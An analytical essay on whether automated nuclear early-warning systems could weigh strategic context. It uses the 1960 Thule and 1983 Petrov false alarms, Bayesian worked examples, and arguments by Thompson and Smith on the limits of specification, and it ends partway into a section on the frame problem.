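# Can an automated warning system weigh whether an adversary would attack now?

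## Two false alarms and the question they raise

An early-warning system is a network of radars, satellites and computers designed to detect missiles heading towards a country and alert the people who would decide how to respond. The United States brought its first missile-warning radars into service in 1960, and the Soviet Union built its own system over the following two decades. A missile would take 33 to 46 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study of the American radars. The Air Force wanted at least 15 minutes of warning.

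American and Soviet warning systems have both raised false alarms. In two of the best-known cases, one from each country, officers are said to have disbelieved the alarm partly because an attack at that moment, or in that form, made no sense to them. A radar echo contains no information about whether an attack would make sense. The two cases raise the question of whether people can give a machine that information, and whether the machine would use it well.

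### How a reading becomes an alert

A signal here means a report from a sensor or warning system that an attack may be under way. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command rulebook that divides producing a signal into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking a launch out of a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction to separate launches that threaten somebody from those that don't. Notification means sending the result to the command centers.

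The first American radar station, at Thule in Greenland, did this with four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. According to Ray, each antenna projected two fans of radar beams, one at 3.5 degrees of elevation and the other at 7. A missile rising over the horizon would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer could use the range, direction and speed of the echoes to approximate the missile's path, then calculate roughly where it had come from and where it would land. Displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado, then showed the launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, and an alarm level.

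Such a system uses a classifier, a program that assigns an observation to a category, here "attack" or "no attack". A false alarm is a signal of attack when there is no attack. A miss is a real attack that the system fails to report, or that it reports but people disbelieve. Designers can trade one error against the other, since a classifier that reacts to weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. According to the rulebook that Hayes describes, this balance is adjustable, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". American commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed when the warning concerns short-range missiles in a regional war, but they want almost none when it concerns an attack on the United States itself.

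The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes the human levels above the classifier in the American system as an escalating series of conference calls. Any command center can apparently start the lowest-level call. The next, a Threat Assessment Conference, brings in officers up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and can involve precautions such as launching airborne command posts. Only the highest-level call includes the President.

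The people on those calls know things that radar does not measure, such as whether there is a crisis, where the other side's leaders are, and how its generals have said they would fight. This is strategic context, meaning knowledge of the adversary's situation, aims and habits apart from the signal itself. It is evidence about the adversary's intent, meaning what the adversary has decided or is disposed to do, as distinct from what it is able to do.

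### Thule, 5 October 1960

The Thule station was unfinished and had been in service for less than a week. The original plan included separate tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but they were left out of the first phase of construction because money was short. Work on Thule's only tracker began that month. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that nobody had thought about the moon.

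On 5 October the moon rose into the radars' field of view and sent back an echo. The display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. Ray records a penetration of the lower fan, followed 20 minutes later by one of the upper fan. That is a very slow climb for a missile, whose whole flight would last about 40 minutes. No predictions of impact followed, and Ray says this is why NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers later found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer.

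*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret 1975 history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives much the same account. Moon echoes appeared, the computers predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, took the alarm to be false. Neither history's account mentions the detail that made the incident famous.

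In a 1961 article in Amerikai Magyar Szó, a Hungarian-American newspaper, Slemon, the Canadian Air Marshal in charge of NORAD that day, asks one of the officers where Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is in New York City. The Soviet premier had come for the United Nations General Assembly, and This Day in the 60s' *October 1, 1960* (2006) describes how a speech of his caused an uproar there four days before the alarm. It seemed inconceivable that Moscow would launch an attack with its own leader in New York. The 1961 article calls this "one reason" for not retaliating, but later retellings give it more weight. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Slemon asks NORAD's chief of intelligence where Khrushchev is, is relieved by the answer and calls off the alert.

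TIME, reviewing a television re-creation of the night in the early 1960s, leaves out Khrushchev. More than a hundred objects appear on the screens, but the computers show no point of origin or impact points for them, and as the minutes pass the commander decides that this is not a missile attack. *New Yorker review of Eric Schlosser's "Command and Control"*, which Energy Skeptic reposted from the magazine, gives two grounds, that Khrushchev was in New York and that no missiles landed.

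The accounts also disagree about nearly everything else. In an early-1960s press clipping, *4-Minute Nightmare*, the radar signals a single missile. In a 1973 book excerpted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive, aircraft scramble and crews fuel missiles for twenty minutes, though the book also calls the radar "White Alice", which according to Ray was a communications network in Alaska. Wright and the New Yorker review both report that the computers gave the attack a certainty of 99.9 percent, but that figure doesn't appear in the two official histories' accounts of the night. Wright adds that in some versions the staff calmly check the system and in others there is something close to panic.

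The official histories deserve the most weight on the sequence of events, especially Ray's, which drew on the radar program's own reports. They may still make NORAD look less flustered than it was. The story of the Khrushchev exchange appeared too early to be a late legend, and it doesn't conflict with the account of the missing impact points, since an officer could easily have noticed that they were missing and also asked about Khrushchev. So it's plausible that context was one of the reasons. There is little evidence for the much stronger claim that the question about Khrushchev settled the matter.

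### Serpukhov-15, 26 September 1983

The Soviet case is better documented, mainly because the officer at the center of it gave interviews. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command center south of Moscow for the Oko satellites, which watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of a launch. The military had formally accepted the system only in December 1982.

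Shortly after midnight a siren went off. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov described a red screen with the word "launch" on it and an alert whose reliability the system rated "highest". A minute later the system reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, fills in the procedure. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, is probably the closest student of this episode. A computer algorithm generated the alarm, which went automatically to the next command center up. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and there they saw no confirmation of a launch. Petrov then reported that in his assessment the alarm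 was false. (The BBC's introduction has him deciding not to report the launches to his superiors at all, but further down the same article he phones army headquarters to report a malfunction.)

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer what they call a guess about what the satellite had seen. The satellite was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometers up, and in line with both the sun and a missile base in Montana. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite one after another, which would explain why the count of launches rose. A Soviet commission reportedly reached a compatible conclusion, that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

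Petrov most often said he disbelieved the alarm because of the number of missiles. According to Russia Matters, he had been through many briefings in which an American attack was always massive, but the system reported only five missiles. Podvig adds that an attack out of the blue seemed unlikely to Petrov despite the tension, that false alarms were known to happen, and that the system was new. Petrov also told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checkpoints before the system confirmed it, and he wasn't sure that this was possible under the circumstances.

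Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that the ground-based radars, which Petrov trusted more, showed nothing unusual. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a radar on the ground can't see a missile until it rises above the horizon. Forden and his colleagues put the warning time from those radars at 15 minutes at most, against perhaps 30 with the satellites. If Petrov decided in the first few minutes, the radar screens would have been empty in a real attack too. The BBC article also mentions a group of operators who told him they had registered no missiles. These may be the same people who did the visual check, in which case their evidence came from the satellite that had produced the alarm.

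He wasn't certain, either. "I thought the chances were 50-50," he told TIME in 2015, adding that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Unlike the rest of what he said, that last remark is a reason to act as if the alarm were false, whatever the odds.

Podvig doubts the popular story that Petrov saved the world. Writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he argues that the Soviet Union had no policy of launching on warning and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil. There were at least three layers of assessment above the satellite command, and Podvig is sure that one of them would have recognized the mistake. If they had all failed, the most the General Staff could have done was issue a preliminary command, which makes the forces able to receive a launch order but doesn't launch anything. Podvig still thinks Petrov made a good call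 under pressure, and says that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have averted a war. In Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018), Podvig is slightly less certain, saying "we don't know what would have happened."

### Which reasons are in dispute

The reasons in the two cases fall into three kinds.

| Reason for doubt | Thule, 1960 | Serpukhov-15, 1983 |
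|---|---|---|
| About the adversary | Moscow would not attack while Khrushchev was in New York | Washington would not attack out of the blue, or with only five missiles |
| About the instrument | Days old; tracks with no origin and no impact point | Under a year in service; known to give false alarms; an alert that looked too clean |
| About other sensors | None recorded | No visual confirmation; nothing on the ground radars |

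Checking an alarm against a sensor's record and against other sensors is ordinary engineering. Engineers can count how often a satellite has been wrong, and they can require confirmation from a second sensor that works on different physical principles. American procedure already requires such confirmation, under the name "dual phenomenology". The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes a case from June 1980, when a faulty chip changed some of the zeros in routine messages, so that they reported first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Commanders called off the alarm because the satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles, and they did not need a theory of Soviet intentions to do so.

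Reasons about the adversary are harder. Podvig describes a general Soviet expectation, not only Petrov's, that nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war, and thinks that this allowed the people on duty to dismiss alarms that arrived without one. But context can also make a false alarm more convincing. In the summer of 1983, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), hardliners in the Kremlin were increasingly convinced that an American attack was imminent. One of them, in Petrov's position, might have taken five missiles for the start of it. The 1961 newspaper article makes a similar point about Thule: if Khrushchev had been working from a blast shelter, the moon would have looked more like an attack.

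These two nights are also limited as evidence because there was no attack on either of them. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have been right both times. The cases show that people do reason about the adversary when a warning comes in, and that a system can be wrong at its highest level of confidence. We can't learn from them how often that reasoning would lead someone to dismiss a real attack.

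### The question

Could an automated warning system do what Slemon and Petrov are said to have done? That is three questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next.

- **Can the context be represented?** "The Soviet premier is in New York" is an easy sentence to store in a computer. It is much less clear how a designer in 1958 would have thought of storing it, or how a program would have picked it out of everything else in that week's newspapers.
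- **Can it be weighed correctly?** Somebody, or something, has to decide how much less likely an attack becomes when the premier is abroad or the count is five, and how far a tense autumn pulls the other way. There is little to learn from. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, objects that nuclear crises are rare, depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, and leave hardly any data on which to train an AI system.
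- **Should anyone rely on the result?** Even a machine that weighed the context well might be the wrong thing to trust, if nobody could check its reasoning in the ten minutes available. And a probability isn't yet a decision. Petrov put the odds at even and still called the alarm false.

One view is that strategic context is a probability like any other, which a machine can combine with the sensor evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Another is that nobody can write down the relevant context in advance, which the computer scientist Henry Thompson argued using the example of the moonrise at Thule. A third is that a person should keep making the judgment, however good the machines become.

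## The view that context is a probability a machine can use

An officer who asks whether Moscow would attack while its leader is in New York is asking how likely an attack was before the radar reported anything. Statisticians call this probability the prior. On the first view, once somebody has supplied the prior, only arithmetic remains. Bayes' rule determines how far a signal should raise the prior, and a computer can apply the rule instantly and consistently.

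The American warning system did something like this during the Cold War. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command and author of *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, as saying that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. By his account, positive indications from any two of them were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Barrett and colleagues compare the role of this strategic context to that of a prior, but counting it as one of three equal votes is a crude way to use a probability, and Bayes' rule offers a more exact one.

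### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest when stated in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% means odds of 1, and 1% means odds of about 0.01. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. The posterior is the probability of an attack after taking the evidence into account. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the probability of an attack. For example, an empty radar screen has a likelihood ratio of 1 if no missile could have cleared the horizon yet.

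Blair worked through a case in an essay for Physics and Society's *FPS April 2004 Newsletter* (2004), prompted by the intelligence failures over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September. A leader is 99.9% sure that a dictator is hiding weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence service, which is right three times out of four, looks for them and finds nothing. That report is a third as probable if the weapons exist as if they don't, so the odds that they exist fall from 999:1 to 333:1, and the leader is now 99.7% sure. It would take seven such reports in a row for the leader to think the weapons more likely absent than present. Blair argues that somebody with a strong prior ought to change their mind slowly, and that this isn't dogmatism. People who start far apart will still end up agreeing if the reports keep coming.

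Blair applied the same reasoning to missile warning. With the Cold War over, he wrote, American and Russian leaders would find a deliberate attack so implausible that they would rightly disbelieve the first warning, until a stream of reports from several reliable sensors changed their minds. But by his account, a president would get a 30-second briefing and then have between zero and 12 minutes to choose a response, which leaves little time for a long series of reports.

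Blair was describing how a rational leader should think, not proposing to give the job to a computer. But a computer can easily do the calculation if somebody can supply the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year, and the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises one false alarm a year. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The year is divided into ten-minute windows, roughly the time people might have to judge a signal.

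A year contains 52,560 such windows, so the prior probability of an attack in any one of them is 0.01 divided by 52,560, or about 1 in 5.3 million. The chance of a false alarm in the same window is 1 in 52,560. A signal is therefore about 52,000 times more probable if there is an attack than if there is none. Even with this likelihood ratio, the prior is so small that the posterior odds are only 0.0099, which means the probability that the attack is real is about 1%.

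The length of the window doesn't matter, because it cancels out:

posterior odds = detection rate × (attacks per year ÷ false alarms per year)

If attacks come once a century and false alarms once a year, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real attack.

Context changes this probability. If an attack is 100 times as likely as usual during a crisis, the posterior odds rise to 0.99 and the probability to about 50%. A crisis could conceivably be that dangerous, since over 13 days, the usual count for the Cuban missile crisis, the total chance of an attack would be about 3.5%. Khrushchev's trip would lower the probability. If Moscow were 20 times less likely to attack while he was in New York, an alarm that otherwise meant a 1% chance of attack would mean a 0.05% chance.

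The same radar signal can mean a 1% chance of war in a quiet week and a 50% chance in a crisis. A classifier without context has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be badly wrong in at least one.

Barrett and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. They combined past false alarm rates with estimates of how likely commanders would be to pass an alarm upward and leaders to launch on it. Under their main assumptions, the United States or Russia had an average estimated 2% chance each year of launching in response to a false alarm. The figure fell to about 1% when they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in a calm period. All of the remaining risk came from crises, though their most likely figure was one crisis in fifty years, lasting 13 to 30 days. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7% around the 2% figure.

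### What the number of missiles adds

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. This enters the calculation as a likelihood ratio rather than a prior, because it concerns what the signal looked like, so he couldn't have applied it before the siren went off.

If half of all faults would show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred would, a count of five is 50 times more likely in a fault than in an attack. That count therefore divides the odds of an attack by 50. In the worked example, the posterior probability of an attack drops from 1% to about 0.02% in a calm period and from 50% to about 2% in a crisis.

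Setting a prior and setting a likelihood ratio require the machine's designer to know different things. To judge how much Khrushchev's trip matters, the designer has to understand the Soviet leadership. Weighing the missile count means knowing American war plans and what the satellite tends to report when it goes wrong. The counting is easy, and Podvig writes that the Soviet system already sorted its alarms into levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch".

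The weak point is the assumption that only one attack in a hundred would be small. A government might try a limited strike, or a rogue crew might launch without orders. If one attack in ten were small, a low count would appear in about 11% of attacks. A fault would then be less than five times as likely as an attack to produce a count of five missiles, and the probability of an attack, given that count in a crisis, would be 18% instead of 2%. Petrov's reason would be of little use if someone had launched a few missiles without permission.

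In that case, though, mistaking the attack for a fault might also do less harm. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. The number of missiles detected is therefore relevant to how to respond as well as to whether the attack is real.

### How often the alarm is false

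A fault can also produce a false warning of the attack that everyone expects. In the early hours of 9 November 1979, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. According to a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, he was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

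Software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure. The number of missiles would not have helped that night, because the software's writers had meant it to look like a real attack. Podvig describes a similar Soviet case from January 1978. The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, and the General Staff received an alarm about a missile attack from China. A command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

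The lack of detections from the other sensors was much better evidence in 1979. If those sensors would detect 99% of real attacks, and an attack would already be visible to them, the lack of detections divides the odds of an attack by about 100. That would bring even the 50% probability after the alarm in the worked example back down to 1%.

American systems raised three more false alarms, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The number over a longer period depends on which level of alert is counted. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD held 999 Missile Display Conferences from 1977 to 1983 to look into indications from a single sensor system. The yearly number ranged from 43 to 255 and averaged about 143. NORAD held Threat Assessment Conferences, the next level up, twice a year in three of those years and not at all in the other four. No American false alarm is known to have reached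 the level that includes the president.

One false alarm a year therefore roughly matches the middle level. For the lowest level, with 143 false alarms a year, the same calculation gives a posterior probability of about 0.007% in a calm period.

These figures are old, and Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has not released any since the mid-1980s. They may also be poor predictors of future faults, because engineers repair the faults they find, and a machine would need the rate of faults that nobody has found yet. False alarms are also not always independent. According to a Senate report, the one on 6 June happened because NORAD was running its computers to reproduce the one on 3 June. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter to be prepared for "another, unrelated malfunction" some day.

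### Correcting a trained classifier

A modern classifier would probably learn from examples rather than follow a hand-written formula. There are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so its designers would have to simulate them, and they would want many. If half the training examples are simulated attacks and half are false alarms, the classifier's probabilities will be right only if half of all signals in actual use come from real attacks.

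To correct the classifier's output using Bayes' rule, the system converts it into odds, divides by the odds of an attack in the training data, and multiplies by the odds in the real world. An output of 99% means odds of 99. The training odds were 1, and in the worked example the real odds, given that there is a signal, are 0.0099. The corrected odds are therefore 0.98, which means an attack is about as likely as not. In the crisis, the same output would mean a 99% chance of attack. An advantage of this view is that the classifier doesn't have to be retrained when the political situation changes.

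But someone still has to supply the new base rate. In 2002, Saerens and others published a method for estimating it from a batch of new cases whose true categories are unknown. The method starts with a guess, uses it to correct the classifier's outputs, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This makes sense for a hospital that sees thousands of patients. A warning system might have only a few serious alarms, all of them false, and past alarms can't show how likely an attack has become this week. The correction also assumes that real attacks would look like the simulated ones, which nobody can check.

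### How probable is probable enough?

Whether to act on a signal at a posterior of 50% depends on the decision threshold, the posterior above which acting is better than waiting.

Call the probability of an attack *p*. If commanders act and there is no attack, they cause a harm of C_false. If they wait and the attack is real, waiting causes an additional harm of C_miss, over and above what the attack would have done anyway. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × C_miss. Acting is better when the second is larger, which works out as:

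*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for acting is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 99% if acting wrongly is 99 times as bad as waiting wrongly. Petrov thought the odds were even, but he considered acting wrongly far worse than waiting wrongly, which fits his remark about not wanting to start a world war.

Every possible action has its own threshold. During the June 1980 alarm, American bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. That does little harm if the alarm is false, so a posterior of 1% might well justify it, although the other side may notice. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a defense official would give no assurance that they wouldn't. Launching missiles needs a higher threshold because a mistaken launch is irreversible. After the June alarms, the Pentagon required NORAD's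 commander to determine that the country was "under attack" before anyone went beyond basic precautions. Podvig notes that the Soviet threshold for a preliminary command wasn't prohibitively high, because that command wasn't a launch order.

The formula leaves out commanders' option to wait a little and look again, which usually brings more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice for an intelligence analyst who can alert a decision maker now or hold off until more is known. The better choice depends partly on how much time the decision maker would need to respond.

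How long a country can wait before launching depends on its weapons. Launching before the enemy's missiles land only saves the weapons and command posts they would have destroyed, because it doesn't stop the missiles themselves. If enough of a country's forces would survive, C_miss is small, and the threshold for launching rises close to 100%.

Soviet planners seem to have reasoned this way. According to Podvig, they considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but chose to ride out an attack and then retaliate, which meant putting missiles in hardened silos. One Soviet document suggests the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure. In 2015 a group of American and Russian generals similarly argued that both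 countries could give up launching on warning without weakening deterrence, because both have forces that can withstand a first strike (Common Dreams, 2015).

A serious objection is that surviving missiles are useless if nobody is left to order their launch. Barrett and colleagues say that fear of disruption to command was one reason both sides learned to launch before an attack landed. In response to this danger, the Soviet Union built backup command centers and special missiles that could carry the launch order directly to the silos. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on "reliable data" about incoming missiles, though Podvig doubts that this makes such a launch the preferred option.

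Reliability and response policy also affect each other. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies, including waiting for the missiles to hit, and found that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is. A country that waits for explosions depends much less on its classifier than one that must decide while the missiles are in the air.

### No attack has ever happened

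The obvious objection is that the 1% isn't based on data. Engineers can count false alarms, but there have been no nuclear missile attacks to count.

Bayesians usually reply that a probability is a degree of belief and doesn't need a count of past cases. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) take this position in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, but they admit that with so little evidence the figures "may be fuzzy". They then ask how a prudent decision maker should treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

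The absence of attacks is at least some evidence of how likely one is. If the chance had been 10% every year since the Thule radar opened in 1960, the probability of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about one in a thousand. At 1% a year it would have been about 52%, and at 0.01% over 99%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10%, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

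The table shows what this does to the worked example, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly chance of attack | Posterior in a calm period | Posterior in a crisis | Crisis, with only five missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% | 17% |

(In the bottom row, a crisis means attacks at a rate of ten a year, or about one every five weeks, which is another reason to distrust it.)

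The probabilities in the crisis column range from 1% to 91% depending on the prior, which nobody can measure. How much this matters depends on the launch threshold. A country that won't launch below 99% would hold back in every cell of the table, even if its prior were very poor. A country with vulnerable forces might have a threshold nearer 50%, so its guess at the prior could decide whether it launches. The objection is therefore strongest for the countries under the most pressure to act quickly.

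More evidence also makes the prior matter less. If a second, fully independent sensor raised an alarm in the same ten minutes, the calm-period figures would range from 84% to 99.98% instead of from 0.01% to 9%. Blair makes the same point about people who start far apart and end up agreeing.

Choosing a neutral prior to avoid the guess can have odd results. Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that a leader would launch on a serious false alarm, which has never happened. They started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. For a crisis, they had no cases to learn from, so the average stayed at one half. For calm periods, they had one case in which a leader didn't launch, which lowered the average to a third (*Appendix and Supplement*, 2013).

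That one case was in January 1995, when a Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket from Norway. President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal during the incident. Podvig doubts this because he finds no disinterested source who confirms it, and there is some evidence that officials merely showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked the day after the incident. If Podvig is right, Barrett and colleagues had no cases, and their estimate for calm periods should go back up to one half. A risk estimate shouldn't depend that much on whether Yeltsin used his terminal that day. Barrett and colleagues say their method is better suited to giving a range than a best estimate, and a machine with a prior for nuclear attack should probably report a range too.

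### A crisis changes the false alarms too

In the worked example, a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely but, unrealistically, did not change the rate of false alarms. The generals in the Common Dreams article warn that human and technical errors become more likely when tension is high and decision times are short. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites on the 1979 and 1980 alarms, thinks officials might have been jumpier if tension with Moscow had been serious at the time.

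The procedures also change in a crisis. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD then needed a positive indication from only one sensor system for a high-confidence assessment. It could also count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs were responsible. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat any single-sensor alarm that stays unresolved in a crisis as serious. They estimate that such alarms take between one and six minutes to resolve on average, most likely 3.5. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about 6% of alarms would still be unresolved after ten minutes. At 143 alarms a year, that is roughly eight serious false alarms a year instead of one.

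The posterior depends on how much a crisis raises the likelihood of an attack relative to the likelihood of a false alarm. If a crisis makes attacks 100 times as likely and false alarms ten times as common, the posterior is 9% rather than 50%. If both rise a hundredfold, it returns to 1%, and knowing about the crisis doesn't help the machine determine whether this alarm is real.

Bayes' rule still works if a crisis changes the rate of false alarms, as long as the designer uses the crisis rate during a crisis. But that rate is hard to find. Barrett and colleagues' counts cover seven years without anything like the Cuban missile crisis, their one clear case of an American-Soviet crisis on that scale. So this objection is partly the same as the previous one, because it involves a second number that nobody has been able to observe.

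NORAD's voting rule shows what can happen when designers ignore this problem. In the worked example, the posterior probability of an attack is 99.8% when two independent sensors raise an alarm together in a calm period. It is 50% when one sensor raises an alarm during a crisis, or 9% if false alarms rise tenfold. Both cases counted as high confidence under the rule. Blair saw that tension and a single false alarm could together convince NORAD that an attack was under way. Even the 99.8% figure holds only if the sensors share no faults. The errors of 1979 and June 1980 arose in computers that handled the warning data, where one mistake could make several sensors appear to agree.

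Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate that if the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. If that is even roughly right, a machine that raised its prior probability of attack for a crisis but kept its false-alarm rate from quiet years would be most overconfident during the crisis, when a false alarm could trigger an attack.

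## The view that relevant context cannot be written down in advance

A system that uses Bayes' rule can account for Khrushchev's trip to New York only after somebody has decided that the trip matters. The designers of the Thule system hadn't thought of the moon, let alone the Soviet premier's travel plans. Some computer scientists and philosophers believe that more careful designers would not have solved the problem, because too many circumstances can change what a warning means for anyone to list them all beforehand.

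### Thompson's argument

Henry Thompson made this case in an essay from the 1980s, written with a group named Computing and Social Responsibility. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had recently installed missiles in Europe within eight minutes' flying time of their targets, and planners hoped that expert systems could make decisions at that speed. An expert system is a program that stores a human specialist's knowledge as rules. One was already helping companies to find mineral deposits. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, argued that no such program could reliably decide whether to launch missiles on warning. The argument runs as follows:

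1. A computer system can judge reliably only if its designers have described, in advance, every circumstance that might affect the judgment.
2. Nobody can do this for missile warning. The range of possible situations is vast, and a reading on an infrared sensor is ambiguous until you know the context in which it occurs.
3. The specification, meaning the designers' description of the situations the system will meet and what it should do in each, will therefore have gaps. The system can then do the wrong thing even if the hardware never fails and the software follows the specification perfectly.
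4. Designers normally find such gaps by putting a system to use, watching it fail and correcting it. A system that launches missiles gives them no second chance.
5. Simulated tests are no substitute, because the people who build the simulation work from the same incomplete description.

Thompson concluded that such systems must never operate without human supervision, and that they should not be used where there is no time to supervise them. Thompson also held that automatic launch on warning could never be made reliable.

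The essay describes a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the units used and bills for the rest. If the customer has used nothing new, the program sends a bill for £0.00. It has followed its rule correctly in a case that nobody foresaw. A more serious example is the New York blackout of 1965. According to Thompson, every computer monitoring the power grid worked exactly as specified, but the specification didn't cover that particular combination of generator problems. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, claims more generally that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

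However, Thompson jumps from saying that automated decisions can't be infallible to saying that they can't be reliable. A system with gaps in its specification might still fail less often than any human crew. The argument therefore depends heavily on the steps about testing. If nobody can try the system in real use, nobody can show that its gaps rarely matter.

Engineers could partly test an automated decision maker by running it alongside the human one, with no power to launch anything, and recording what it would have done. But if there were one serious false alarm a year, thirty years without a mistaken decision to launch would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 10% per alarm. The next alarm might also have a cause unlike any of the previous thirty. And unless there was a war, the trial would not test how the system handles a real attack.

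Thompson also thought that reliable automatic safety systems for nuclear reactors were impossible. That was too strong, since reactors have had automatic shutdown systems for decades. Designers don't need to foresee every cause of a strange reading if shutting down is nearly always a safe response to it. Waiting is a similar option for a country whose missiles would survive an attack, but not for one that feels it must launch within minutes.

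### Programs act on a model of the world

Smith (1985) reached a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Correctness*, with a different argument. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher then at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war. He argued that program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is correct, would not have prevented the alarm at Thule.

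Such a proof shows only that a program satisfies its specification. Suppose the specification requires two numbers, A and B, that multiply to give C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. If the programmer then excludes 1, the program might return −1 and −14.

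Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, a simplified description that includes only some features of the world. For example, some traffic lights rely on sensors that detect the metal in cars, and cyclists have trouble with them because bicycles contain too little. A proof or simulation can show that a program fits its model, but not that the model fits the world, and Smith wrote that there was no theory of how to establish this. The Thule program worked correctly according to its model, but the model did not include the moon.

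Subjects are easier to model when people can define the relevant objects and relationships clearly in advance. Smith calls such areas "systematic domains", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Warehouse stock and the flight paths of airliners come fairly close, but conflict negotiations and anything else that depends on human intentions do not.

This distinction matters for Thompson's main example, the moon's radar echoes. The moon's movements are highly systematic, and engineers dealt with the echoes once they knew about them, so this is a poor example of something that nobody could have put in a specification. A government's reasons for attacking or holding back are a much better example, which makes the argument more convincing about strategic context than about radar echoes.

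### The frame problem and the problem of relevance

Philosophers use "frame problem" to mean the difficulty of telling a reasoning program which facts matter to a situation and which it can ignore. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, pioneers of logic-based AI, introduced the term in 1969 for the narrower problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged.

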